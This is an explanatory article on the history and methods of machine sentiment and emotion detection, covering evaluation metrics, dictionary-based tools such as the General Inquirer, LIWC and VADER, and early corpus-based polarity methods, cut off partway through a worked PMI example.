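# Machine sentiment and emotion detection before and after large language models

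## What sentiment and affect detection is, and how it is scored

Sentiment analysis uses software to judge whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable attitude, and how strongly. Affect detection is the wider task of recognising emotion or mood from text, voices, faces or bodily signals such as heart rate. Companies use such programs to learn what customers think of their products, and researchers use them to follow public opinion through news and social media. Authors use the terms differently. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, uses that term for detecting emotions as well as attitudes, and traces the name to early work on customer reviews. Pang and Lee (2008), in *Opinion mining and sentiment analysis*, use the two terms in their title more or less interchangeably.

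In the 1960s, programs such as the General Inquirer counted words that matched a dictionary. Work on voices, faces and bodily signals began in the 1990s. Pang and Lee date widespread interest in opinionated text to about 2001, when review websites had begun to supply many texts with ratings. For the next decade, most systems were classifiers, which learned from examples like these to assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. Neural networks became the dominant method during the 2010s. From 2018, researchers increasingly started from a pretrained model, a network first trained to predict text and then reused for another task. Large language models (LLMs), which perform tasks described in a prompt, came into wide public use with ChatGPT in November 2022.

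### The tasks

Before classifying an opinion as positive or negative, a system may have to decide whether a sentence contains one, a task called subjectivity detection. Pang and Lee compare "the battery lasts 2 hours" with "the battery only lasts 2 hours", where "only" turns a measurement into a complaint. Subjectivity detection looks for what linguists call private states, which are opinions, emotions, speculations and other states that an outsider cannot observe or verify. Several projects before 2008 found this task harder than the positive-or-negative classification that usually follows.

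Polarity is whether a word or text is positive, negative or neutral. "This laptop is great" is positive. "The stock price rose" is harder to classify because it is good news for most readers but contains no opinion, so a system's builders have to decide in advance how it should handle such sentences.

Positive words can differ in strength, as "okay" and "fabulous" do. The strength of an opinion is different from its position on a rating scale, because a reviewer can feel strongly that a film is mediocre. A neutral opinion, in the middle of the scale, is also different from no opinion, although some papers use "neutral" for both.

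Other systems label text with an emotion. Mohammad's example is "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", which conveys frustration without an overtly negative word. Still others try to identify what an opinion is about. A diner may praise a restaurant's food and complain angrily about the service, and one score for the whole review would hide both judgements. Researchers call a feature such as food or service an "aspect".

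None of these tasks specifies whose feeling the system should report. Mohammad gives the example of Sarah, who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is terrible, but the sentence does not show whether Sarah is sad, since she may be a newsreader. If Drew reports that Jamie gushed about a television episode, the enthusiasm is Jamie's and Drew's own view is unknown. Readers' feelings can also differ, as when supporters of rival teams read about the same result. Most research has tried to detect the feelings of the speaker or writer, usually from the words alone.

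### Dimensions and categories

The builders of these systems turned to psychology, which offered two ways of describing feelings. The older one in this field goes back to 1957, when the psychologists Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum presented a technique called the semantic differential in *The Measurement of Meaning*. They asked many people to rate words and concepts on seven-point scales with opposite adjectives at the ends, such as sweet and sour, or sacred and profane. They then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of scales whose ratings rise and fall together and replaces each group with one underlying quantity, or factor.

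Three factors accounted for most of the variation. The largest, evaluation, was associated with good/bad, beautiful/ugly, kind/cruel and honest/dishonest. Potency was associated with strong/weak, large/small and heavy/light, and activity with active/passive, fast/slow and hot/cold. Simply Psychology's *Semantic Differential Scale* gives the example of a voter who finds a political candidate strong and energetic but still dislikes them. A single scale from unfavourable to favourable would record only the dislike. Most sentiment analysis uses such a scale anyway. In *Measuring Praise and Criticism* (2003), the computer scientists Turney and Littman stated that the polarity they set out to measure was Osgood's evaluative factor.

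Later studies of emotion words produced much the same three dimensions under other names. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from sluggish to energetic, and dominance from submissive to dominant. Anger, sadness and fear are all unpleasant, but anger differs from sadness in arousal and from fear, which is also agitated, in dominance. The scheme remains in use. *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026), one of a series of competitions in which many teams work on the same data, replaces the positive or negative label for each aspect with scores for valence and arousal.

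The other description sorts emotions into categories. Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions (joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise) and tied them to universal facial expressions, a connection that other researchers dispute. Robert Plutchik added trust and anticipation and arranged the eight on a wheel, where opposite emotions face each other and intensity increases towards the centre. Some other emotions are mixtures, such as optimism, which combines joy with anticipation. In appraisal theory, a different tradition, an emotion results from a person's judgement of how an event affects their goals.

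Categories are easy for annotators to understand, but each extra one requires more labelled examples, and for years the cost of labelling kept most projects to a handful. A category also doesn't always determine valence, since a surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant. Labels can be translated between the two schemes, within limits. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, used a grid that places the word "active" at a valence of 2 out of 4 and an arousal of 1 out of 2. They had an LLM either name an emotion, which they converted to numbers with the grid, or give the numbers directly. The two methods produced nearly identical results for valence.

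### Where the correct answers come from

Training or testing a system requires texts with known answers. The easiest answers to obtain are those people have already supplied for other reasons. Researchers have used the stars on Amazon reviews as polarity labels, emoticons as emotion labels, and the division of a newspaper into editorials and news reports as a stand-in for opinion and fact. Such labels contain errors and biases. Ratings on many sites lean towards the positive, and users of one music site traded good reviews so often that they had an abbreviation for it. Pang and Lee argue that the stars usually match what the reviewer meant the text to convey, even when the reviewer was insincere. They also describe 41 cases on eBay in which a buyer wrote clear praise but left a negative rating by mistake.

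A second source is the writer's own report, which is expensive because researchers must find the writers and ask them. Far more often, researchers show the texts to outside annotators, either trained experts or paid online workers, and treat the majority's choice as correct.

How well annotators agree depends on what they are judging and the type of label they use. Agreement on single words is very high. Turney and Littman report 97% agreement among four people who labelled adjectives as positive or negative in an earlier study, and 98% among 25 people in their own, which used only 28 words. Whole sentences are harder because irony, missing tone of voice and cultural differences leave room for interpretation. Mohammad notes that people agree much less on emotion than on, for example, which words are nouns. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) found that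 annotators of customer-service conversations agreed moderately on valence and named emotions, less on arousal, and least on dominance.

Disagreement of this sort limits the score that a system can meaningfully reach. Suppose two careful readers give the same label to 80 posts out of 100, and the other 20 are ambiguous, so nothing in the text settles who is right. A system that matches the first reader on 95 posts agrees with that reader more often than the second reader does, but only by reproducing the first reader's habits or by luck. A majority vote among several readers gives steadier labels and raises the limit somewhat, although the ambiguous posts remain ambiguous. The limit applies only when the labels come from readers. If the writers label their own posts, a system can in principle do better than every reader.

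### Accuracy, F1 and agreement beyond chance

The usual scores are simple to compute. In this invented example, an annotator has marked 10 of 100 customer messages as angry, and a system has marked 12.

| | Annotator: angry | Annotator: not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System: angry** | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **System: not angry** | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of messages on which the two agree, (6 + 84) / 100 = 0.90. This is no better than the accuracy of a program that never marks anything as angry, which would also score 0.90 because it would be right about the 90 calm messages.

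F1 exposes the difference. It combines precision, the share of the system's detections that are right (6 / 12 = 0.50), with recall, the share of true cases that the system finds (6 / 10 = 0.60):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.55

The program that never detects anger has an F1 of 0 for anger. With several labels, researchers often compute F1 for each and take the plain average, called macro F1, so that a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. In this example, the F1 for "not angry" is 0.94 and the macro F1 is 0.74, compared with 0.47 for the program that never detects anger.

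Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If the system and the annotator had handed out their labels at random in the proportions of the table, both would have chosen "angry" on 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2% of messages and "not angry" on 0.88 × 0.90 = 79.2%. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement of 0.804, and kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the system covers:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49

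A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The program that never detects anger scores 0. The same formula can measure agreement between two human annotators, and most published figures for that agreement use it or a related one.

The gap between accuracy and macro F1 can be large because most messages in real conversations are neutral. A classifier that Labat and colleagues trained to detect emotions in Dutch customer messages had an accuracy of 74% but a macro F1 of only 0.43.

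Valence and arousal are numbers, so they need other measures. The most common is the correlation *r*, which is 1 when predictions and correct answers rise and fall exactly together. Researchers report it with the average error size because a system that rated every text one point too high would still have a perfect correlation.

### Expressing, feeling, responding and having

A high score against annotators' labels means that a system recognises the emotion readers find in a text, which may differ from what the writer feels. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who labelled their own posts with 27 emotions or "neutral". Six other people labelled each post, as did five LLMs of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kappa between the writers and the outsiders ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending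 on the emotion. Measured against the writers' labels, macro F1 was 0.32 for annotators of the writer's own age group, gender and race, 0.28 for those who differed on at least two of these, and 0.40 for the LLMs. The LLMs' lead over the annotators most like the writers came entirely from higher recall (0.50 against 0.29); precision was 0.38 for both.

These scores are low partly because the labels are so fine that choosing "annoyance" instead of "anger" counts as an error. But the study may also overstate how well outsiders recognize what authors feel, because authors reported only the emotions their post expressed, which may not be everything they felt.

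The data that Hryhoryeva and colleagues used come closer to measuring feeling itself. Service workers in the United States answered the question "How are you feeling?" in an essay or a list of words, and rated their own valence and arousal at the same time. The system, built on the LLM GPT-5, came first overall among 25 teams, with correlations of 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal. Its scores therefore carry real information about how people said they felt, but leave a lot unexplained. Some of that information came from outside the text being scored, since the good result for arousal depended heavily on writers whose earlier entries and ratings the system had as examples. For predicting how a person's ratings would change by the next entry, the team's best models used the previous ratings and did not use the text. Self-reports are also imperfect, because people may give the answer that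 makes them look well-adjusted.

Responding suitably to an emotion is a separate ability from detecting it. In an experiment by Labat and colleagues, 179 people wrote to what they thought was an automated customer-service agent, while human operators typed the replies. Gratitude made up 34.5% of the emotion labels in the customer's next turn after an operator explained something, 23.5% after an apology, and 11.3% after an expression of empathy. Operators presumably apologised most when things had already gone wrong, so these numbers do not show that apologies did harm. But they suggest that a system that correctly detects annoyance and always responds with sympathy would often leave the customer's problem unsolved.

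Having an emotion is also different from detecting one. A program can correctly report anger in a text by matching "furious" against a word list, but nobody would conclude that the program is angry. A better detector gets a higher F1, but F1 measures agreement with labels, so a higher score isn't evidence that the machine feels anything.

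## Counting words against a dictionary

The oldest programs for detecting attitudes and emotions in text look up each word in a dictionary and count the matches. The people who compile the dictionary make all the psychological judgments, such as putting "furious" under anger, and the program applies them quickly and consistently. Researchers still use the method because it needs no labelled examples, runs on any computer and lets them see which words produced a score.

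### The General Inquirer

Social scientists first did this kind of counting by hand. Rockwell and Sinclair, in *The Beginnings of Content Analysis*, trace it to studies of propaganda during the Second World War and to Bernard Berelson's influential 1952 book on content analysis. Under Berelson's rules, analysts counted only the "manifest" content of a text and ignored the author's motives and anything implied. They also had to define their categories precisely enough that someone else would get the same numbers.

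Rules as strict as these suited a computer. In 1961 Philip Stone and colleagues at Harvard wrote the General Inquirer for the IBM 7090, a mainframe. Its 1968 manual describes roughly the following procedure:

1. The researcher supplies a batch of texts on punched cards or magnetic tape, and the program takes each text one sentence at a time.
2. The program removes common word endings, so that "attacks" and "attacked" both become "attack".
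3. It looks up each shortened word, or stem, in a dictionary that sorts stems into categories.
4. Where a common word has several meanings, rules in the dictionary choose between them.
5. If the stem or the chosen meaning belongs to a category, the program attaches that category's label, called a tag, to the sentence.
6. Optional tests look for combinations of tags and words in the sentence, and add or remove tags accordingly.
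7. The program prints the results, which can include the tagged sentences, the percentage of each tag in each document, and a "leftover list" of words that matched no category.

The leftover list showed researchers what their dictionary lacked. Vasilius, in *Computers in Content Analysis*, a 1970s review, recommends it as a check but warns that it encouraged researchers to expand their dictionaries endlessly. Researchers could also swap dictionaries. By then there were dictionaries for therapists' interviews, folk tales, corporate images and political documents, and the largest of Harvard's covered over 98% of most English material. The version that later sentiment researchers used has more than 11,000 words in 183 categories. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, count 1,915 words labelled positive and 2,291 labelled negative in it.

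One of these dictionaries already looked much like a modern sentiment tool. Ole Holsti, who studied political documents, scored each word from −3 to 3 on each of Osgood's three dimensions (evaluation, potency and activity). "Abandon", for example, scored −2, −2 and −3. Vasilius adds that researchers could have a program reverse a score when the sentence contained a negative.

The tags record which subjects occur in a sentence but very little about how they are connected. "My brother attacked the neighbour" and "The neighbour attacked my brother" get the same tags because they contain the same words. Julius Laffal built a similar system at a hospital in Connecticut. It sorted 20,000 root words into 116 categories and could process a 25,000-word text in about 20 minutes, after an editor had deleted the articles, most conjunctions and the auxiliary verbs. In *Total or Selected Content Analysis*,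 Laffal (1969) acknowledged that the output could show that aggression was a major theme of a text but not who was being aggressive towards whom.

### Genuine and simulated suicide notes

In 1966 Daniel Ogilvie, Philip Stone and Edwin Shneidman published a test of the General Inquirer in which the right answers were known. They used the program to compare 33 genuine suicide notes with 33 that other men had written on request.

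*The Language of Suicide Notes* (Shapero, 2011) describes how Shneidman and a colleague assembled the notes in the 1950s. The genuine notes came from the files of the Los Angeles coroner. For the simulated notes, the researchers approached men in labour unions, fraternal groups and the wider community, and excluded anyone who showed signs of disturbance or morbid thinking. All 66 writers were white, Protestant, American-born men aged 25 to 59. The researchers paired each simulated note with a genuine one whose writer had the same occupational level and was at most five years older or younger, so differences within a pair were unlikely to come from age or class.

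The General Inquirer found 13 categories that were more common in the genuine notes and 15 that were more common in the simulated ones. The genuine notes mentioned more specific people, places and things. They used the word "love" more often, and their instructions were concrete enough for someone to carry out. The simulated notes contained more words for thinking and deciding, except for the verb "know", which appeared in 19 genuine notes and 8 simulated ones. Ogilvie and his colleagues took this as a sign that the genuine writers had already made up their minds.

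Words in the distress and death categories were more common in the simulated notes, so a program that looked only for expressions of distress would have tended to choose the wrong note. The useful information was in words that few people would think of as emotional, such as names and places, and counting every category could detect it.

Some of the 28 differences may be due to chance, since the study counted a category even if its share of the words differed by only 0.03%. But an earlier analysis of the same notes supports the main pattern. In 1960 the psychiatrist Louis Gottschalk and the psychologist Goldine Gleser also found more references to people, things and places in the genuine notes, and fewer to thought processes. They got broadly similar results when they replaced the genuine notes with 37 from Ohio.

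Stone then built a statistical model from about half of the pairs and applied it to the rest. The model picked out the genuine note in 30 of the 33 pairs, whereas guessing would get 16 or 17 right. This result overstates the model's accuracy because it includes the pairs used to build it. Even if all three errors were among the remaining 16 pairs, the model got about 13 of them right, well above chance.

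Choosing between two notes is easier than judging one, because the model only has to find which note has more of the telling features, and the matching has already removed many other differences. A coroner usually has only one note. Ogilvie and his colleagues acknowledged that working without matched pairs was a different problem, and Shapero points out that they never reported how many single notes their method could classify. Other researchers later applied trained classifiers to the same 66 notes.

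### Rabbits from a hat

Some scholars were hostile to *The General Inquirer*, the book in which the suicide-note study appeared. In 1968 the journal *Computers and the Humanities* published three critical reviews of it together. One reviewer, James Merriman, warned that researchers risked finding only what they had put there themselves, like a conjuror producing "rabbits from a hat".

Suppose a researcher believes a politician is hostile and puts "struggle", "enemy" and "defeat" into a category called hostility. The program will report a lot of hostility in a speech about fighting cancer. The count is accurate and reproducible, but it doesn't test the researcher's assumption that those words indicate hostility.

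This objection applies less to the suicide-note study than to most, because the coroner's files settled which notes were genuine before anyone counted a word. If the categories had been useless, the model would have failed on the pairs that Stone held back. The objection applies more strongly to the study's conclusions about the writers' minds. Many words from a category labelled "think" do not prove that a note's writer was pondering suicide, because the dictionary's makers chose that label.

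The following year, the sociologist George Psathas published the first sustained defence of the program, though a qualified one. In *The general inquirer*, Psathas (1969) agreed that the book had been too optimistic and concluded that researchers could apply the system to many subjects, but "neither quickly nor easily". He advised against it for anyone unwilling to make a long-term commitment to computing, and said "caveat emptor" to those who wanted a ready-made tool. He thought that more flexible and better documented systems might fulfil the book's promises in five or ten years. His conclusion is mostly about the labour involved and does not refute Merriman's point.

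Sally Sedelow, who had a doctorate in English, had already been working on a different approach. Her program, VIA, used a thesaurus to find clusters of related words in the text itself and proposed these as themes, which the researcher could edit. Rockwell and Sinclair consider this closer to how scholars in the humanities read. The analyst still has to make choices, but they are easier to see and revise.

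### From categories to ratings

Most later dictionaries kept the General Inquirer's basic design and changed what the entries contained, how people produced them, or both.

Gottschalk and Gleser developed scales for measuring anxiety and hostility in short samples of speech, which trained scorers applied clause by clause. On the anxiety scale, a mention of death counted for three points if it concerned the speaker, two if it concerned another person or an animal, and one if it concerned an object. The scorer added up the points and adjusted the total for the length of the sample. To use such a scale, a program has to work out whom or what a clause is about, which it cannot do with a dictionary alone. *A computerized scoring system for use with content analysis scales* (Gottschalk, Hausmann and Brown, 1975) presented a way to automate the scoring.

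Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC (pronounced "Luke"), went back to plain counting. In the 1980s the psychologist James Pennebaker found that people's health improved after they wrote about upsetting experiences for 15 minutes a day over several days. To find out why, he had groups of research assistants judge the essays, but the task was too complex and their judgements were too unreliable. He and his student Martha Francis then wrote a program that counted a small set of emotion words, and expanded it into a commercial product in the 1990s. *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count* (Pennebaker, Francis and Booth, 2001) documents a new version that ran on ordinary PCs and Macintoshes.

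A later version of LIWC had almost 4,500 words in 76 categories, including 406 words for positive emotion and 499 for negative emotion. It outputs tallies, and Rockwell and Sinclair describe it as simpler than the General Inquirer, which had rules for words with several meanings and tests for combinations of tags. That simplicity helped make LIWC popular, and researchers applied it to texts ranging from tweets to couples' instant messages. It also made LIWC unable to distinguish strong sentiment from mild sentiment. Hutto and Gilbert note that "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" get the same score because each contains one positive word.

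Ratings solve that problem. Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang published the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW) in 1999. People rated its 1,034 words for pleasure, arousal and dominance on scales from 1 to 9. On the pleasure scale, "betray" averages 1.68, "bland" 4.01, "dream" 6.73 and "delight" 8.26. A program can score a text by averaging the ratings of the words it recognises. Because ANEW has only about a thousand words, the program may recognise very few in a short message.

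Saif Mohammad and Peter Turney of the National Research Council Canada extended the idea to named emotions. For the NRC emotion lexicon, which covers about 14,000 words, they asked online workers whether each word was associated with any of Plutchik's eight emotions, and whether it was positive or negative. Before answering, workers had to choose the word's closest synonym from a short list. This showed them which meaning to judge, and caught those who did not know the word or were clicking at random. The entries record associations, so "funeral" can count towards sadness even in a neutral sentence about a funeral director's taxes.

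People had to judge every word in all of these dictionaries. Other researchers tried to avoid this work by having programs infer the polarity of words from large collections of text.

### One sentence through VADER

C. J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert of Georgia Tech released VADER in 2014. It combined a dictionary of sentiment ratings with a few rules of grammar and punctuation. They designed it for social media and started with more than 9,000 candidates, including emoticons, slang and abbreviations such as "LOL". Ten online workers who had passed a reading test and a training session rated each candidate from −4 to +4. Hutto and Gilbert asked them for the rating that "most other people" would choose, which had produced more uniform answers in pilot tests. They then discarded items that averaged zero or on which the raters disagreed widely, leaving about 7,500.

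To find the rules, two experts studied 800 tweets and noted what made a feeling seem stronger or weaker. Hutto and Gilbert then measured some of these effects by rewriting 30 tweets in several ways and having people rate all the versions. Putting an emotional word in capitals moved the average rating away from zero by 0.733. Adding a word such as "extremely" moved it by 0.293, and replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark moved it by 0.291. Hutto and Gilbert used these numbers almost unchanged in the program.

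The following invented sentence uses most of the rules:

"The food wasn't very good, but the service was GREAT!"

Only "good" and "great" are in the dictionary, with published values of 1.9 and 3.1. The adjustments below come from *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, the version of VADER in a widely used toolkit for the programming language Python.

| Step | "good" | "GREAT" |
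|---|---|---|
| Value in the dictionary | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Capitals: add 0.733 | – | 3.833 |
| "very": add 0.293 | 2.193 | – |
| "wasn't": multiply by −0.74 | −1.6228 | – |
| "but": multiply by 0.5 before it and by 1.5 after it | −0.8114 | 5.7495 |

The two results add up to 4.9381. The exclamation mark adds another 0.292 in the direction of the total, which makes 5.2301. A last formula squeezes the total, *x*, into the range from −1 to 1:

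score = x / √(x² + 15) = 5.2301 / √(27.354 + 15) ≈ 0.80

The same formula gives 1.9 / √(3.61 + 15) ≈ 0.44 for a sentence whose only listed word is "good". VADER's *Python Code Example* shows a score of 0.4404 for "The book was good."

Hutto and Gilbert treat anything above 0.05 as positive and anything below −0.05 as negative, so a score of 0.80 is strongly positive. Most readers would probably call the sentence mixed. The score depends heavily on which clause comes last. "The service was GREAT, but the food wasn't very good!" expresses the same two opinions but scores −0.20 by the same steps. This makes some sense, because English speakers tend to put the point they care about after "but". Still, the restaurant couldn't learn from either score that the customer liked the service and disliked the food.

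VADER scores "wasn't very good" as more negative than "wasn't good" (−1.62 compared with −1.41) because it strengthens "good" before reversing it. This is also questionable, since many English speakers consider "wasn't very good" the milder complaint.

VADER also looks for negation only in the three words before an emotional word. Hutto and Gilbert say this window catches nearly 90% of the cases where a negative reverses the meaning. In "I don't think the food was good", "don't" falls outside the window, so VADER counts only the positive word and gives the sentence 0.44, the same score as "The book was good."

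### VADER and individual human raters

Hutto and Gilbert evaluated VADER on 4,000 tweets and 200 more that they wrote to test its rules. Twenty people rated every tweet, and the average of their ratings served as the correct answer. VADER's scores had a correlation of 0.881 with that average, compared with 0.888 for individual raters. When the scores were reduced to positive, neutral and negative, VADER had an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for individual raters.

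The second comparison, which made VADER famous for outperforming humans, showed that it predicted a crowd's opinion better than one member of the crowd did. VADER had an advantage because each value in its dictionary was the average opinion of ten people whom Hutto and Gilbert had recruited, trained and screened in the same way as the crowd. Averaging dilutes the individual habits and mistakes that affect a single rater's scores.

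Part of the gap probably also comes from turning numbers into labels. A person who rates a mildly positive tweet 0 has labeled it neutral, but an average of twenty ratings will seldom be exactly 0. That person can be very close to the average and still have the wrong label. This would explain why humans did slightly better on correlation and much worse on F1.

The score of 0.96 was also far higher than usual for the time. Hutto and Gilbert wrote that other systems that sorted social media posts into the same three classes tended to have accuracies of around 60%, though on different data. Such a large difference suggests that these tweets, or the way they were labeled, suited VADER unusually well.

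To compare VADER's word list with others, Hutto and Gilbert added VADER's rules to LIWC, the General Inquirer, ANEW and several other dictionaries, so that only the words differed. LIWC, the General Inquirer and ANEW wrongly classed many tweets as neutral, presumably because they lacked the slang and emoticons that expressed the feeling. Adding the rules to the dictionaries and classifiers raised their correlations by an average of 5.2% and their F1 by 2.1%. Most of VADER's lead over the older dictionaries therefore came from its choice of words.

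### Where counting fails

Many words have more than one meaning, but a dictionary usually gives each word one entry. Hutto and Gilbert give the example of "catch", which is negative when it means a problem in a contract and neutral when it means a fisherman's haul. Vasilius notes that "bear" means different things in a circus and on Wall Street, and that it can also be a verb, as in bearing a strain. The General Inquirer had rules for some ambiguous words. Laffal's program counted the first two meanings of every ambiguous word, whether or not they applied. VADER's code lists seven phrases as exceptions, including "the bomb" (3 points), "bad ass" (1.5) and "yeah right" (−2). A comment in the code leaves others, such as "under the weather", for future work.

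Specialist vocabularies cause the same trouble on a larger scale, because a word can have one dominant meaning in everyday English and another in a profession. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011), the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald applied the Harvard list of negative words, from the General Inquirer, to the annual reports that American companies file with regulators. Almost three-quarters of the matches were words that are not normally negative in finance. The list includes "tax", "cost", "liability" and "foreign", as well as "vice", which in an annual report is usually followed by "president". Other entries mainly identify the industry, such as "mine" in a mining company's report or "cancer" in the report of a company that makes cancer drugs.

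Errors like these don't cancel out in a large sample. A mining company's reports will score as more negative than a software company's every year, however well the mining company is doing, and a researcher who compares the two will find a large, consistent but meaningless difference. Loughran and McDonald addressed this by making a new list of negative words for financial texts. Their list works for company reports, but someone studying hospital records or legal contracts needs to build another.

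A recent test suggests that a specialised list can still mislead. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, examined 85 interviews with four public figures who talk about finance and politics, including the investor Ray Dalio and the economist Kenneth Rogoff, to test whether they sound more certain when they are pessimistic. Chen's dictionary had separate lists for negative words, emphatic words such as "absolutely", and hedges such as "perhaps". Counted by month, negative and emphatic words rose and fell together for all four speakers, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.93. Chen then had an LLM label each of the 32,625 sentences as positive, negative or neutral and as emphatic, hedged or neutral. With these labels, Dalio's correlation dropped from 0.85 to 0.21, and the other three speakers' correlations were negative or close to zero. For Rogoff and the geopolitical analyst Peter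 Zeihan, negative statements were associated with hedging instead.

Chen attributes the discrepancy to the dictionary, but the arithmetic may also contribute. The printed formula divides the month's total word count by the average length of one interview. A month with five interviews would therefore score about five times as high on every list as a month with one, and this alone could make the lists rise and fall together. It would also explain why, in the dictionary results, negative words correlated as strongly with hedges as with emphatic words. The LLM's results are percentages of sentences, so they do not have this problem. The fall from 0.85 to 0.21 is therefore not a reliable measure of the dictionary's errors.

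The individual sentences are better evidence. Chen found a speaker who described himself as "never absolutely totally confident". Both "never" and "absolutely" are on the emphatic list, so the dictionary counted an admission of doubt as a display of certainty. The program did reverse positive and negative words after a negation, but that rule could not help with words that express degree. Chen groups the errors by whether they come from sentence structure, multiple meanings, or the lack of a dictionary entry for what the speaker is doing. "I am convinced this will happen" expresses certainty but contains none of the listed emphatic words. A negation rule also would not help with "inflation" and "debt", which are both on the negative list, so an economist who reports that inflation has fallen still adds to the count of negative words.

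A sentence can also express an opinion without using any opinion words. Pang and Lee's example of a complaint that a battery "only lasts 2 hours" contains nothing for VADER to match, so it scores 0, the same as a plain statement of fact. Faint praise is just as difficult. VADER's documentation gives "At least it isn't a horrible book" a score of 0.431, almost the same as the 0.4404 for "The book was good." The program correctly reverses "horrible", but the resulting score overstates the speaker's praise.

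In 1952, Berelson restricted content analysis to what a text states openly, which excluded implied opinions. People who read reviews for a living cannot exclude them, because customers often complain by describing what happened. Adding more words to the dictionary doesn't help much, because neutral words can describe a bad experience. "Two hours" is a poor battery life for a laptop and a long time to wait for a waiter.

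## Working out a word's polarity from the words around it

From the late 1990s onwards, researchers had programs estimate the polarity of words from large collections of ordinary text, to avoid compiling dictionaries by hand. These methods rely on writers' tendency to put favourable words near each other, and likewise unfavourable ones.

### Adjectives joined by "and" or "but"

In *Predicting the Semantic Orientation of Adjectives* (1997), Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown sorted adjectives into positive and negative by looking at the conjunctions that joined them. They expected adjectives joined by "and" to share a polarity and adjectives joined by "but" to differ. For example, a tax proposal can be "simple and well-received" or "simplistic but well-received", but "simplistic and well-received" sounds wrong. They wanted to find antonyms automatically, not to analyse reviews.

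They used 21 million words from the *Wall Street Journal* of 1987. From the adjectives that appeared at least 20 times, they removed those with no polarity, such as "medical", and those whose polarity depended on context, such as "cheap". They labelled the remaining 1,336 by hand, 657 as positive and 679 as negative, before checking any conjunctions. A program then found 9,296 different pairs of joined adjectives in the newspaper. In 2,748 of these, both adjectives were on the labelled list, and the expected pattern appeared:

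| Conjunction | Pairs | Pairs with the same polarity |
|---|---|---|
| and | 2,294 | 82% |
| or | 305 | 77% |
| but | 214 | 31% |
| All conjunctions | 2,748 | 78% |

The system turned this pattern into labels for individual words in three stages:

1. **Judging pairs.** The program counts how often two adjectives occur together in each kind of conjunction. A regression multiplies each count by a weight learned from labelled pairs and adds up the results to get a total, *t*. It then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, *y* = e^*t* / (1 + e^*t*), where a value near 1 means that the adjectives probably share a polarity.
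2. **Forming two groups.** The program treats 1 − *y* as the distance between two adjectives, and uses 0.5 for adjectives that never occur together. It splits the adjectives into two groups at random, then repeatedly moves whichever adjective most reduces the distances within the groups, until no move helps.
3. **Naming the groups.** The program labels the group whose words are more frequent on average as positive, because English speakers generally use the favourable member of a pair of opposites more often.

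For single pairs, the regression was right 81% of the time. Adding a rule that words such as "adequate" and "inadequate" have opposite polarities raised this to 82%. Most of that accuracy required no learning, since a program that always guessed "same polarity" would have scored 78%, and one that also treated "but" as a sign of difference would have scored 81%. The regression was useful mainly because it gave a measure of confidence for each pair.

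The grouping stage was more accurate when adjectives had more links to others. The program put 78% of adjectives in the right group in a test of 730 with at least two links, and 92% in a test of the 236 with at least five. It labeled the groups correctly as positive or negative every time. The misplaced words included "disturbing" in the positive group and "pleasant" in the negative one.

Many weak clues can together give a fairly reliable answer. In a simulation where 80% of the links were right, Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown needed about 7 links per adjective to exceed 90% accuracy and 12 to exceed 99%. Results on the newspaper data were somewhat worse, probably because real links are spread less evenly than simulated ones.

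The test was easier than real use would be, because people had already removed the neutral and ambiguous words. The method also suits adjectives better than nouns. Turney and Littman point out that nouns of opposite polarity can be joined by "and" without sounding odd, as in "love and death" or "the rise and fall of the Roman Empire".

### Reviews scored with "excellent" and "poor"

"Unpredictable" is a complaint about a car's steering but may be praise for a film's plot. Peter Turney's *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002) therefore scored two-word phrases to decide whether a review recommended its subject.

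His program first identifies each word's part of speech and extracts neighbouring words that fit one of five patterns. One pattern is an adjective followed by a noun, as in "low funds". Another is an adverb followed by an adjective with no noun after it, as in "very handy". The patterns exclude proper nouns so that a product's name cannot affect the result.

The program then measures how strongly each phrase is associated with "excellent" and "poor", which Turney chose because review sites often use them to describe five stars and one star. The measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two expressions occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

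PMI(*a*, *b*) = log₂ [ p(*a* and *b*) / (p(*a*) × p(*b*)) ]

Here p stands for probability. PMI is 0 if the expressions occur together as often as they would by chance, 1 if twice as often, and −1 if half as often. The polarity of a phrase is its PMI with "excellent" minus its PMI with "poor".

Turney estimated the probabilities with AltaVista, a search engine that covered about 350 million English web pages. Its NEAR operator found pages where two expressions occurred within ten words of each other. The phrase's own frequency and the total number of pages cancel out in the subtraction, which leaves:

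polarity = log₂ [ (hits for phrase NEAR "excellent" × hits for "poor") / (hits for phrase NEAR "poor" × hits for "excellent") ]

Suppose a bank review contains three phrases, and that "excellent" occurs on 10 million pages and "poor" on 8 million. All the counts here are invented.

| Phrase | Hits near "excellent" | Hits near "poor" | Ratio in the brackets | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly staff | 4,000 | 400 | (4,000 × 8) / (400 × 10) = 8 | 3 |
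| local branch | 250 | 200 | (250 × 8) / (200 × 10) = 1 | 0 |
| long queue | 50 | 160 | (50 × 8) / (160 × 10) = 0.25 | −2 |

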